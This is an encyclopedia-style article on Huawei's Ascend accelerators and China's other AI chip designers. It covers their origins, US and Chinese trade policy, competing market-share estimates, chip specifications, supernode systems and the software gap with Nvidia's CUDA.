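# Huawei Ascend and China's other AI chipmakers: market share, chips and manufacturing capacity

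## The companies and how they came to compete

Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, designs the Ascend family of AI accelerators, which are chips built to train or run artificial intelligence models. It sells them mostly in servers for data centres. Ascend is the best-selling Chinese family of accelerators, and its domestic rivals are Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Alibaba's T-Head, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX. For years, the American company Nvidia dominated the market and the Chinese companies had only small shares. From 2022 the US government restricted what Nvidia could sell in China, and the Chinese government later began steering buyers towards domestic chips. The Chinese companies now compete to supply Nvidia's former customers.

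### What an accelerator does, and who makes it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it consists mostly of multiplying those weights by the numbers that represent the input. An accelerator can do many thousands of these multiplications at a time, compared with a few on an ordinary processor. Market researchers divide accelerators into GPUs and non-GPU accelerators. GPUs are general parallel processors first developed for computer graphics; Moore Threads, Nvidia and Nvidia's American competitor AMD sell them. Non-GPU accelerators, which include Ascend and Cambricon's chips, are designed more narrowly for AI. The term NPU, or neural processing unit, covers any processor, or block within a larger chip, that does the arithmetic of neural networks, including the small ones in phones. In a data centre, the arithmetic units would often sit idle waiting for data,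 so more powerful accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data quickly.

Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights. Software feeds the model sample data, measures the error in its output, calculates how much each weight contributed to that error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process. Training a large model can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks. The chips have to exchange results in every round, so slow links between them delay the whole job. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The weights no longer change, and requests from different users are largely independent, so a modest group of chips can do useful work. Inference is the easier market to enter for a company with a weaker chip or immature software, and several of the Chinese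 designers began there.

Most of these companies are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay a foundry to manufacture them. The foundry prints many copies of the design on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and cuts it into pieces, called dies. Some dies are defective, and the fraction that work well enough to sell, called the yield, largely determines how many chips a designer gets for its money. Changing foundries is slow because engineers fit a design to one foundry's manufacturing process and must redo much of the work for another. Cambricon's share-sale prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2020), lists its dependence on foundries among the risks to investors. The company bought its wafers mainly from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, and warned that it could not replace such suppliers quickly or cheaply. By December 2025, Huawei and six of its rivals depended on a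 single process at SMIC, a Chinese foundry, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025).

### Cambricon's licence and Huawei's own design

Huawei's first AI hardware in a mass-market product came from Cambricon, which is now its competitor. Chen Tianshi, a researcher at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded Cambricon in Beijing in March 2016. The institute gave the company an exclusive, permanent licence to some of its patents. Cambricon's first product, the Cambricon 1A, was an IP core, a ready-made circuit design that another company can build into its own chip. Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon licensed the 1A and put it in the Kirin 970, the processor of Huawei's 2017 Mate 10 phone (CnTechPost, *IPO prospectus unveils Cambricon's mystery*, 2020). The next flagship processor, the Kirin 980, also included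 a Cambricon NPU. Nearly 100 million phones have used Cambricon's technology, according to KrASIA's *Huawei's previous partner Cambricon to become China's first AI chip stock*.

HiSilicon was close to being Cambricon's only source of income. The licence brought in fixed fees and royalties, and the amounts in Cambricon's prospectus show how much of the business rested on them:

| Year | Cambricon's revenue (million yuan) | From HiSilicon (million yuan) | HiSilicon's share |
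|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 98.34% |
| 2018 | 117.0 | 114.3 | 97.63% |
| 2019 | 443.9 | 63.7 | 14.34% |

Huawei was already preparing a replacement for Cambricon's cores during the best of these years. In October 2018 it announced the first two Ascend chips, the 310 for inference and the 910 for training, both based on its own NPU design, Da Vinci. In 2019 it built smaller Da Vinci cores into its new Kirin phone chips, and in August it launched the Ascend 910 commercially. Huawei now had its own cores for both phones and data centres, and no longer needed Cambricon's. According to EqualOcean's *Cambricon*, Huawei had signed four contracts with the company. Three were complete in 2018, the last ran to the end of 2019, and no new orders followed.

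HiSilicon's share of Cambricon's revenue fell from 98 to 14 per cent mainly because Cambricon's total revenue almost quadrupled, so the drop makes the break between the two companies look more sudden than it was. HiSilicon's payments fell by 44 per cent in 2019, partly because Cambricon had handed over the designs during 2018 and had less to book in fixed fees the year after. The loss of HiSilicon's business was clearer in the first quarter of 2020, when licensing revenue from all customers was 3.2 million yuan, 77 per cent less than a year before.

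Cambricon's new revenue came from data centres. It had released its first data-centre chip, the Siyuan 100, in 2018 and the Siyuan 270 in 2019, so it began changing direction before the licence ran out. In 2019 complete computing clusters supplied 67 per cent of revenue, and chips and cards another 18 per cent. Revenue was still concentrated, as it had been when one customer dominated. The two phases of a single computing centre in Hengqin, a district of the southern city of Zhuhai, accounted for 61 per cent of the year's revenue. Sugon, a server maker with roots in the same institute as Cambricon, bought 81 per cent of the cards.

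Cambricon had also begun to compete with Huawei. Its prospectus names Huawei's HiSilicon as a direct competitor in phones, data centres and the smaller devices between them, and lists the Ascend 910 beside Nvidia's A100 and V100 as the main competition for Cambricon's coming Siyuan 290. Cambricon spent 543 million yuan on research and development in 2019, more than its revenue. It cited press reports that put HiSilicon's spending at about US$2.4 billion, some thirty times as much, though HiSilicon's budget also covered phone and network chips. Cambricon's shares began trading in Shanghai on 20 July 2020, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. The listing still gives it direct access to public investors, which HiSilicon lacks.

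### The other rivals

Kunlunxin, one of two Huawei competitors that grew up inside internet companies, began as a unit of Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine. The unit's engineers spent much of the 2010s speeding up Baidu's services with reprogrammable chips, and Baidu announced a chip of its own, the first Kunlun, in 2018. Baidu turned the unit into a separate company in 2021 and kept a majority of the shares. Kunlunxin's main product is the Kunlun line, which includes the P800 accelerator. The company filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 1 January 2026.

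T-Head is the chip arm of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. Alibaba formed it in 2018 from its own research team and C-SKY Microsystems, a designer of small embedded processors that it had bought earlier that year. T-Head's first AI chip, the Hanguang 800 of 2019, ran inference for Alibaba's own services. Its main accelerators now are the Zhenwu series, which Alibaba revealed in January 2026. The press reported that month that Alibaba was preparing T-Head for its own stock market listing.

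Like Cambricon, Hygon is an independent chip designer with a connection to Sugon, which is Hygon's largest shareholder. It began with a licence from AMD, which agreed in 2016 to share the design of its Zen server processors through two joint ventures. The licence covered general-purpose processors, which are still a large part of Hygon's business. Its AI accelerators are a separate line of GPU-like chips called DCUs (deep computing units), and their software is similar enough to Nvidia's to make existing programs easier to transfer. Hygon's shares have traded in Shanghai since August 2022. A plan to merge with Sugon, announced in 2025, collapsed that December.

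The remaining three are younger, and all went public within a month of one another. Zhang Wen, a former president of the facial-recognition company SenseTime, founded Biren in Shanghai in 2019 and recruited engineers who had worked at American chip companies. Biren designs only data-centre GPUs. It introduced its first, the BR100, in 2022 and listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026.

Zhang Jianzhong founded Moore Threads in 2020, after running Nvidia's business in China. The company has followed Nvidia's model more closely than any other Chinese chip designer has. It sells GPUs for games and professional graphics as well as AI, all built on an architecture called MUSA. Its data-centre line is the MTT S series. The company listed in Shanghai on 5 December 2025.

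Chen Weiliang and two colleagues, all formerly at AMD, founded MetaX, also in 2020. It concentrates on data-centre GPUs. Its main product, the Xiyun C series, handles both training and inference, while a smaller series handles only inference. MetaX listed on the Shanghai exchange on 17 December 2025, after Moore Threads.

Huawei, the internet companies' chip units and the independent chipmakers have different commercial goals. Huawei is owned by its employees and is not publicly listed. It sells Ascend chips inside complete servers and clusters with its own networking equipment and software. It also runs a cloud business that competes with Alibaba's and Baidu's, so a large internet company that standardises on Ascend strengthens a rival. That gives internet companies a reason to support other suppliers even where Huawei's product is better.

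For Alibaba and Baidu, chips are mainly a cost. Designing their own gives them a supply that no competitor controls, and their own data centres guarantee initial demand. But neither company gains from a shortage of good foreign chips. Alibaba owns the chip designer T-Head, yet it was among the companies that obtained US approval to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful accelerator. Outside sales matter more once a chip unit prepares to list on a stock exchange, but other cloud companies are reluctant to buy from Alibaba or Baidu, a problem similar to Huawei's.

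Cambricon, Hygon, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX run no large cloud service, so they can present themselves as neutral suppliers. But they also have no in-house demand, so they must win every customer from outside, and they rely on investors to fund their next chips. They benefit most directly from Nvidia's absence and would suffer most from a loss of foundry capacity, because they sell little besides chips.

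### How two governments opened the market

The US has restricted the Chinese designers and Nvidia through separate measures. The main measure against the designers is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to organisations on the list. The department added Huawei in May 2019, Hygon in June 2019, Cambricon in December 2022, and Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023. The October 2023 additions did not include Kunlunxin, T-Head or MetaX. Listing restricts the design software, equipment and manufacturing a company can obtain from abroad, but not its sales to Chinese customers. Further rules in 2020 ended Huawei's access to TSMC. US policy thus set back the listed companies' production over the same years in which it protected them from Nvidia, their strongest competitor.

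That protection came from US export controls on Nvidia's chips. In October 2022 the US government barred exports to China of accelerators above certain thresholds of computing and communication speed, which excluded Nvidia's best data-centre chips. Nvidia responded with slower versions for China. A tighter rule a year later excluded those too, so Nvidia designed an even weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, then relented that summer. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (ABC News, 2026) quotes an interview in which Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Huang was campaigning against the controls and had reason to stress the loss, but Nvidia's earlier dominance is not in dispute.

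China began discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips just as the United States began to ease its limits on selling them to China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and in September it told large internet companies to stop ordering another chip Nvidia had made for China. By November officials had issued guidance that new data centres with state funding should use only domestic AI chips.

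Nvidia's H200 was much stronger than anything the company could previously sell in China under the controls. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, President Trump said he would allow its sale to approved customers. The US government began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026. It also imposed a 25 per cent tariff, which applied because the Taiwanese-made chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

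The Chinese government then restricted the imports. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that by early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval for large-scale entry to the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months, also according to unnamed sources. Nvidia's own accounts show US$2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

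Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as his interim replacement. Five days later Kress told investors that the company had stopped shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter, as Betz (2026) also reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. The US had by then permitted H200 sales to China for ten months, so the opportunity for Huawei and its rivals at the end of 2026 depends at least as much on Beijing's import policy as on American export controls.

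## Estimates of market share, and what company accounts show

The fullest counts of AI accelerators shipped in China come from IDC, an American market-research firm. Reuters saw its reports on 2025 and the first half of 2026, and other outlets carried the figures. Suppliers shipped about 4 million accelerator cards in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), and 2.008 million in the first half of 2026, according to Newtalk (2026). Nvidia led in both periods, but its shipments fell 44 per cent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from somewhat more than 300,000 to 572,000.

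| Supplier | Cards, 2025 | Share of all cards, 2025 | Cards, first half of 2026 | Share of all cards, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7% | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 90,000–100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |
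| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | no figure | no figure |
| All Chinese suppliers | 1.65 million | 41% | no figure | no figure |

The press reported some of IDC's figures as units and others as percentages, so some entries in the table are conversions and carry rounding errors. The 2026 shares come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, adds T-Head's unit count and puts Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads at between 50,000 and 100,000 cards each. These totals count every card equally, whether it is a cheap inference card or the most powerful chip on the market.

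### Huawei's share among Chinese suppliers

Huawei's share of all accelerators shipped in China rose from 20 to 28 per cent. Its share of Chinese-designed accelerators was 49 per cent in 2025 (812,000 of 1.65 million). For 2026 there is no published total for the Chinese companies and no figure for AMD. Subtracting Nvidia's 678,000 cards from the overall 2.008 million leaves 1.33 million, and Huawei's 572,000 are 43 per cent of those. Because the 1.33 million includes AMD's cards, Huawei's share of Chinese-designed accelerators was at least 43 per cent.

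Huawei's share would have stayed at 49 per cent only if AMD had shipped just under 170,000 cards in six months, more than it shipped in all of 2025. That is possible but unlikely. Newtalk gives total GPU shipments as 991,000, which leaves 313,000 for AMD and the Chinese GPU makers together. If AMD had shipped 170,000 of those, the Chinese GPU makers would have shipped about 145,000 between them, including at least 50,000 from Moore Threads. If AMD kept up its 2025 pace, Huawei's domestic share was about 46 per cent.

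Leaving AMD in both totals avoids the guesswork, and gives Huawei a share of non-Nvidia cards of 45 per cent in 2025 and 43 per cent in the first half of 2026. Huawei gained on Nvidia but did not clearly gain on its Chinese rivals.

In the first half of 2026, T-Head shipped almost exactly as many cards as in an average half of 2025. Huawei shipped about 41 per cent more than its 2025 half-year average, and Cambricon at least 55 per cent more. AMD and the smaller Chinese designers together shipped roughly 390,000 cards, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

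One of IDC's figures does not fit the others. Newtalk reports that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon hold 95 per cent of the market for non-GPU accelerators, which came to 1.016 million cards. Even at the top of the ranges for their shipments, the four shipped about 905,000 cards, or 89 per cent. The 95 per cent may be a share of a different total, so the split between GPUs and other accelerators is weaker evidence than the company totals.

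### Why other estimates put Huawei higher

Several well-known estimates give Huawei half the market or more. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with a research arm, expected Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators for cloud data centres in 2026, with Huawei supplying over 50 per cent. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) puts the growth at 136 per cent, which implies a 2025 total of about 900,000. That is little more than half of the 1.65 million Chinese cards IDC counted in 2025, presumably because the high-end category omits many of the cheaper cards that smaller companies sell. Huawei's share is therefore larger in that category. The two firms' unit figures for Huawei are close, since half of 2.123 million is 1.06 million and Huawei would ship 1.14 million in 2026 if its second half matched its first.

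The claim that Huawei will take 60 per cent of the Chinese market seems to come from a misreading. *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives the figure without naming a forecaster. It quotes a Financial Times report in support, but the quoted line is about sales growth of at least 60 per cent, not market share. The claim still appeared in September 2026, in Hart's *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (2026).

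The Financial Times reported that Huawei expected about US$12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, compared with US$7.5 billion in 2025. According to National Technology News' *Huawei set to capture ‘largest share’ of China’s AI chip market* (2026), the forecast is based on orders Huawei had already received, and the Financial Times cited two people with knowledge of the matter for their size. Orders are a firmer basis for a forecast than an analyst's estimate of demand, but Huawei still has to make and deliver the chips.

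Dividing Huawei's US$12 billion forecast by an estimate from the American bank Morgan Stanley gives a share of 57 per cent, which is close to 60. The bank expected Chinese suppliers to sell about US$21 billion of AI chips in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). This is a share of Chinese suppliers' revenue, so it excludes Nvidia and AMD. An earlier Morgan Stanley report, from March 2026, gave Huawei 63 per cent and Cambricon 11 per cent, according to a Korean summary, valley.town's *China AI GPUs* (2026). The summary does not specify the basis, but the numbers fit a share of Chinese suppliers' sales much better than a share of the whole market.

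The brokerage Bernstein's estimate is the hardest to reconcile with IDC's. It predicted that in 2026 Huawei would have about 50 per cent of the whole Chinese market, AMD about 12 per cent and Nvidia only 8 per cent, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). Nvidia's low share explains only part of the gap. If Nvidia's cards in IDC's count were cut to 8 per cent of the total, Huawei's share would rise from 28 to about 40 per cent. The remaining ten points would have to come from measuring revenue instead of units, or from a much stronger second half for Huawei. Bernstein's estimates for 2025 have also changed. In December 2025 it put Nvidia's share for that year at 54 per cent, close to IDC's 55. By June 2026, ABC News reported, its estimate for the same year was about 40 per cent, with Huawei roughly level.

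Estimates of the Chinese companies' combined share vary just as widely. At a conference in June 2026 TrendForce forecast 79 per cent of the AI server market for the year, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. That total was made up of 56 per cent for independent suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon and 23 per cent for internet companies' own chips. Morgan Stanley's October forecast was 45 per cent, but it called this a self-sufficiency rate, which may measure Chinese output against everything buyers want, including chips they cannot get. IDC's count for the first half implies at least 53 per cent, even if AMD shipped nearly all the GPUs that did not come from Nvidia or Moore Threads. TrendForce and IDC differ even on 2025, a year already over, for which TrendForce gave foreign suppliers 34 per cent and IDC gave them 59 per cent. The two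 firms must define the market differently, or disagree about how many Nvidia chips entered China.

Another weakness of IDC's forecasts for 2026 is that they depend on higher shipments in the second half. IDC expected total accelerator shipments to grow by 19 per cent in 2026 and GPU shipments to fall by 9 per cent. To meet the first forecast, suppliers would have to ship about 2.75 million accelerators in the second half, 37 per cent more than in the first half. To meet the second, they would have to ship at least 1.15 million GPUs, compared with 991,000 in the first half. That minimum assumes that Nvidia and AMD supplied all the GPUs in the 2025 total. IDC made these forecasts before Nvidia stopped shipping its H200-generation products to China in November. If GPU shipments do not recover, Huawei's share of the total will rise without any extra sales of its own.

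Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in mid-September 2026 that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. He said this was based on the data Huawei could collect and that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, a caveat that 东方财富网 quotes in full. The headline of ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) omits the caveat and presents the overtaking as a fact. According to IDC, Nvidia was still ahead in the first half of the year, when it shipped 106,000 more accelerators than Huawei. Xu may have been right about the summer months, since Huawei was growing in China and Nvidia was shrinking there. He may also have been right about revenue, at least if one counts only the data-centre chips that Nvidia sells to China under licence. But Huawei benefits from being known as the market leader, because its customers want a supplier with a future.

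### How Nvidia's share can be both zero and 34 per cent

In the spring of 2026 Jensen Huang said in an interview that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero". Nvidia's annual report described the company as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre computing market. At that time Nvidia had American licences to sell the H200 there but had not shipped any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). When deliveries began, they brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in China in the first half of the year.

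Huang and IDC were probably describing different things. Huang was talking about direct sales of advanced data-centre chips to Chinese customers, which export controls had stopped. IDC counts accelerators that reach the Chinese market. It did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34 per cent, or whether they include the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, as 凤凰网 noted in *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026). The H200 cannot account for much of the total.

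Nvidia hardware has other ways into Chinese data centres. Server makers and distributors can sell stock that Nvidia delivered earlier. Some buyers run AI models on gaming cards, and Morgan Stanley's *China's AI Accelerators*, from April 2026, describes strong demand in China for the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. Other hardware is smuggled in, and ABC News mentions several recent cases. It is unknown how much each route contributed to IDC's number. The uncertainty also affects Huawei's total share, which would be 43 per cent instead of 28 if all 678,000 Nvidia cards were removed from the count.

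Huang's figure of zero also served his campaign against the export controls, and Huawei had its own reasons to agree. Nvidia's and Huawei's statements support each other, but they are not independent evidence.

### What the companies' accounts add

Listed companies have to publish their revenue and profit, so their accounts can be used to check outside analysts' estimates. Half-year results are usually unaudited, but they are more reliable than forecasts. Moore Threads had revenue of 1.736 billion yuan (US$257 million) in the first half of 2026, up 147 per cent and more than in the whole of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Its net loss shrank by 96 per cent. Biren's revenue rose by nearly 2,000 per cent to US$183.9 million, Hart reports. The percentage is so large because Biren had sold only about US$9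 million a year earlier. Hart's title wrongly applies that percentage to Chinese AI chip sales in general.

Moore Threads and Biren are still tiny beside Huawei. If Huawei reaches its US$12 billion for the year, it will take in about as much in an average two weeks as the two companies together did in half a year.

Fast growth has not made the smaller companies secure. Moore Threads' revenue rose by 147 per cent, but its gross profit, which is revenue less the direct cost of what it sold, rose by 104 per cent, so its gross margin fell from about 69 to 57 per cent. The fall could be due to a change in what it sells or to lower prices. Morgan Stanley observed in April that some Chinese vendors had begun cutting prices to win share. By contrast, the price of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, had reportedly risen by about 20 per cent that spring. Of the three listed designers that Morgan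 Stanley compared, Cambricon made a profit in 2025, while MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, another Chinese GPU maker, did not.

Revenue also helps explain why Huawei looks stronger in some estimates than in IDC's. The next table shows each company's 2025 revenue per accelerator counted by IDC, at an exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

| Company | Accelerators, 2025 | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue per accelerator |
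|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (AI chips only) | 812,000 | US$7.5 billion | about US$9,200 |
| Kunlunxin (estimate) | 116,000 | about 6 billion yuan | about US$7,200 |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | 1.64 billion yuan | about US$3,500 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | 1.03 billion yuan | about US$2,900 |

Huawei shipped about twelve times as many accelerators as MetaX but earned more than thirty times as much revenue from them. It shipped seven times as many as Kunlunxin and earned about nine times as much. These ratios are rough because Huawei's revenue comes from a press report, Kunlunxin's comes from a Morgan Stanley estimate, and the two GPU makers' revenue may include other products. But the differences are too large for rounding to explain, so a count of cards understates Huawei's lead over the smallest companies. The revenue figures also support the order of magnitude of IDC's card counts.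 Moore Threads' revenue for the first half of 2026, divided by the 50,000 to 100,000 cards that IDC counted, is US$2,600 to US$5,100 a card, in line with the other GPU makers.

Published accounts don't give separate accelerator sales for Huawei or T-Head, which together supplied 65 per cent of Chinese-designed accelerators in 2025. Huawei is unlisted, and its published annual results combine Ascend with other products. Alibaba doesn't report T-Head's results separately. Hygon's published revenue includes its general-purpose processors, so it is a poor guide to accelerator sales.

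Morgan Stanley estimated that about half of Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue came from outside customers, and most of the rest presumably came from its parent, Baidu. Because a parent company can choose what it pays its own subsidiary, revenue from Baidu is weak evidence of what the chips would sell for in open competition. The bank's estimates of Kunlunxin's 2026 revenue ranged from 7 to 13 billion yuan. If Kunlunxin completes its Hong Kong listing, its prospectus will have to show how much of its revenue comes from Baidu.

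## How the chips compare, and who buys them

Card counts don't measure how much work each card can do. Makers describe that mainly by arithmetic speed, memory size and memory bandwidth. They give arithmetic speed in teraflops, or trillions of calculations a second. The figure depends on the number format, because a chip usually processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, though less precisely. Memory size limits how large a model one chip can hold, and bandwidth is how fast memory can supply data to the arithmetic units.

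Training depends mostly on arithmetic speed and the links between chips. Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time and rereads the model's weights from memory for each one, so memory bandwidth matters more.

| Chip | Speed in teraflops (number format) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Release |
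|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | on sale by 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (8-bit) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | early 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | late 2026 |
| T-Head Zhenwu 810E | | 96 GB | | January 2026 |
| T-Head Zhenwu M890 | | | | May 2026 |
| T-Head Zhenwu V900 | | 216 GB | | due early 2027 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | | | | successor, the 690, due 2026 |
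| Kunlunxin M100 | | | | due 2026 |
| Moore Threads MTT S5000 | | | | 2025 |
| MetaX C600 | | | | |

The Huawei figures come from Epoch AI, an American research group. The V900 figures come from a T-Head specification sheet, as reported in ChinaTechNews's *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* is the source for the 810E, Cambricon and Kunlunxin, and Semicon Leaders Asia's *Chinese AI Chip Firms See Big Sales Growth After US Export Curbs* is the source for the S5000's date. Cells are blank where there is no reliable figure, and the table omits Hygon and Biren for the same reason. Tom's Hardware gives the 810E's memory bandwidth as about 700 GB/s, less than a fifth of the Nvidia H20's, though it calls the two chips largely comparable. That number is more likely the speed of the link between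 chips, which T-Head also quotes for the V900.

The 910C's arithmetic speed is calculated here from Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI rates the 950 at about half of Nvidia's H100 and expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Those figures are consistent only if each 910C equals roughly 0.8 of an H100, or 780 teraflops at 16 bits. A study by the bank MUFG, cited by Tom's Hardware, also puts the 910C close to the H100. The 950, Huawei's newest chip, is therefore slower at arithmetic than its predecessor, the 910C, chiefly because Huawei made the dies smaller. Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, which fits the 950DT's memory better than its arithmetic.

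### A worked example

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek has published code that reaches 425 teraflops on an Ascend 950, or 98.5 per cent of the chip's peak, according to the Chinese financial outlet 第一财经 in *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (2026). That puts the peak at about 430 teraflops, presumably at 16 bits, since the 8-bit figure is more than twice as high. Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 teraflops in the same format. If the 810E matches the H20 in arithmetic, 100,000 Ascend 950s can do as many calculations a second as about 290,000 810Es, although IDC would count each chip as one card.

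Huawei says the Atlas 350, a card that uses the 950PR, has almost three times the H20's computing performance, which agrees with this ratio. A 910C would equal more than five 810Es in computing performance. These ratios apply to training and prefill. In decode, the difference could be much smaller or even favour T-Head, depending on the 810E's true bandwidth.

Cards on sale may also fall short of Huawei's roadmap. Tom's Hardware reports 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth for the Atlas 350, against 1.6 TB/s in the roadmap. DeepSeek's figures imply 430 teraflops, which is below 500, half of the roadmap's 8-bit speed. Both shortfalls are about an eighth. A supply-chain source told the newspaper 经济观察报, in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), that when chips miss the top specification, Chinese designers commonly ship them in a reduced configuration.

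T-Head's V900, due to go on sale in early 2027, could change the comparison. It has more memory than any Ascend in the table. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the most powerful AI chip in China and said it has three times the performance of the M890. Alibaba has not published the chip's speed in teraflops, so nobody outside the company can check those claims.

### Joining chips into one system

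Large models need far more computing power and memory than one chip can provide. Makers therefore build supernodes, groups of chips with links so fast that software can treat the group almost as one machine. Slower networks connect the supernodes into clusters. Fast links speed up training, and in inference they help most with mixture-of-experts models. These models consist of many specialised parts and send each token to only a few of them. An operator can spread the parts over many chips, so each chip holds less of the model.

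Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical cables between racks. Each chip can send 0.4 TB/s to any other, even when all of them transmit at once. Nvidia's comparable system links only 72 chips, at 0.9 TB/s each. Epoch AI rates 384 910Cs as equivalent to about 300 H100s, and a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s as equivalent to about 245. Huawei's system therefore beats the Nvidia rack on paper by using more than five times as many chips, which increases power consumption and the number of failures.

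The successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and connects 8,192 chips, with 64 in each rack, 16 racks in each pod and eight pods in all. Huawei gives it 1 TB/s per chip, but that figure means something different here because the long routes between pods carry shared traffic. A chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but a distant chip may not receive it at that rate. Huawei has not published measurements of how much the shared routes slow transfers. Epoch AI still considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia, although it finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that they make up for the weaker chips. An Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips should follow at the end of 2027.

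Huawei's rivals have also adopted supernodes, which dominated the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai by July 2026, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *China's AI sector pivots to system-level "super-nodes" as chip curbs bite*. T-Head has a supernode with M890 chips, and Baidu has suggested that supernodes of new Kunlunxin chips could perform 50 per cent better than the previous generation. T-Head quotes a link speed of 1,200 GB/s per chip for the V900. This may not be comparable with the lower figure for the Atlas 950, because chipmakers often add the two directions together, while Epoch AI's figure for Huawei counts only one. Wu also said that a single cluster could hold 500,000 V900s. That number isn't comparable with the 8,192 chips in Huawei's supernode, because a cluster includes the slower network between supernodes.

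### CANN, CUDA and the cost of moving a model

An accelerator needs software that turns a model into instructions for that chip. Nvidia's CUDA supplies compilers, communication tools and libraries of operators, which are the basic steps of a model, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Developers have written software for CUDA for years. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, first released in 2018. *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training a text-and-image model on Ascend chips, compares the two layer by layer and finds a Huawei counterpart for each main part of CUDA. CANN's gaps were in rarely used operators, third-party tools and help from other users.

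Those gaps add work even in inference. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes moving two services from Nvidia GPUs to Ascend. One used a language model to grade other models' answers, and the other tested models that interpret medical images. The researchers called the work "far from a recompile". They traced many failures and hard limits to the accelerator, its compiler and operators, and Huawei's inference plug-in. None of these problems was specific to the researchers' own models, and Huawei's documentation covered few of them, so the next customer may have to discover them again.

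DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the training run never finished, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

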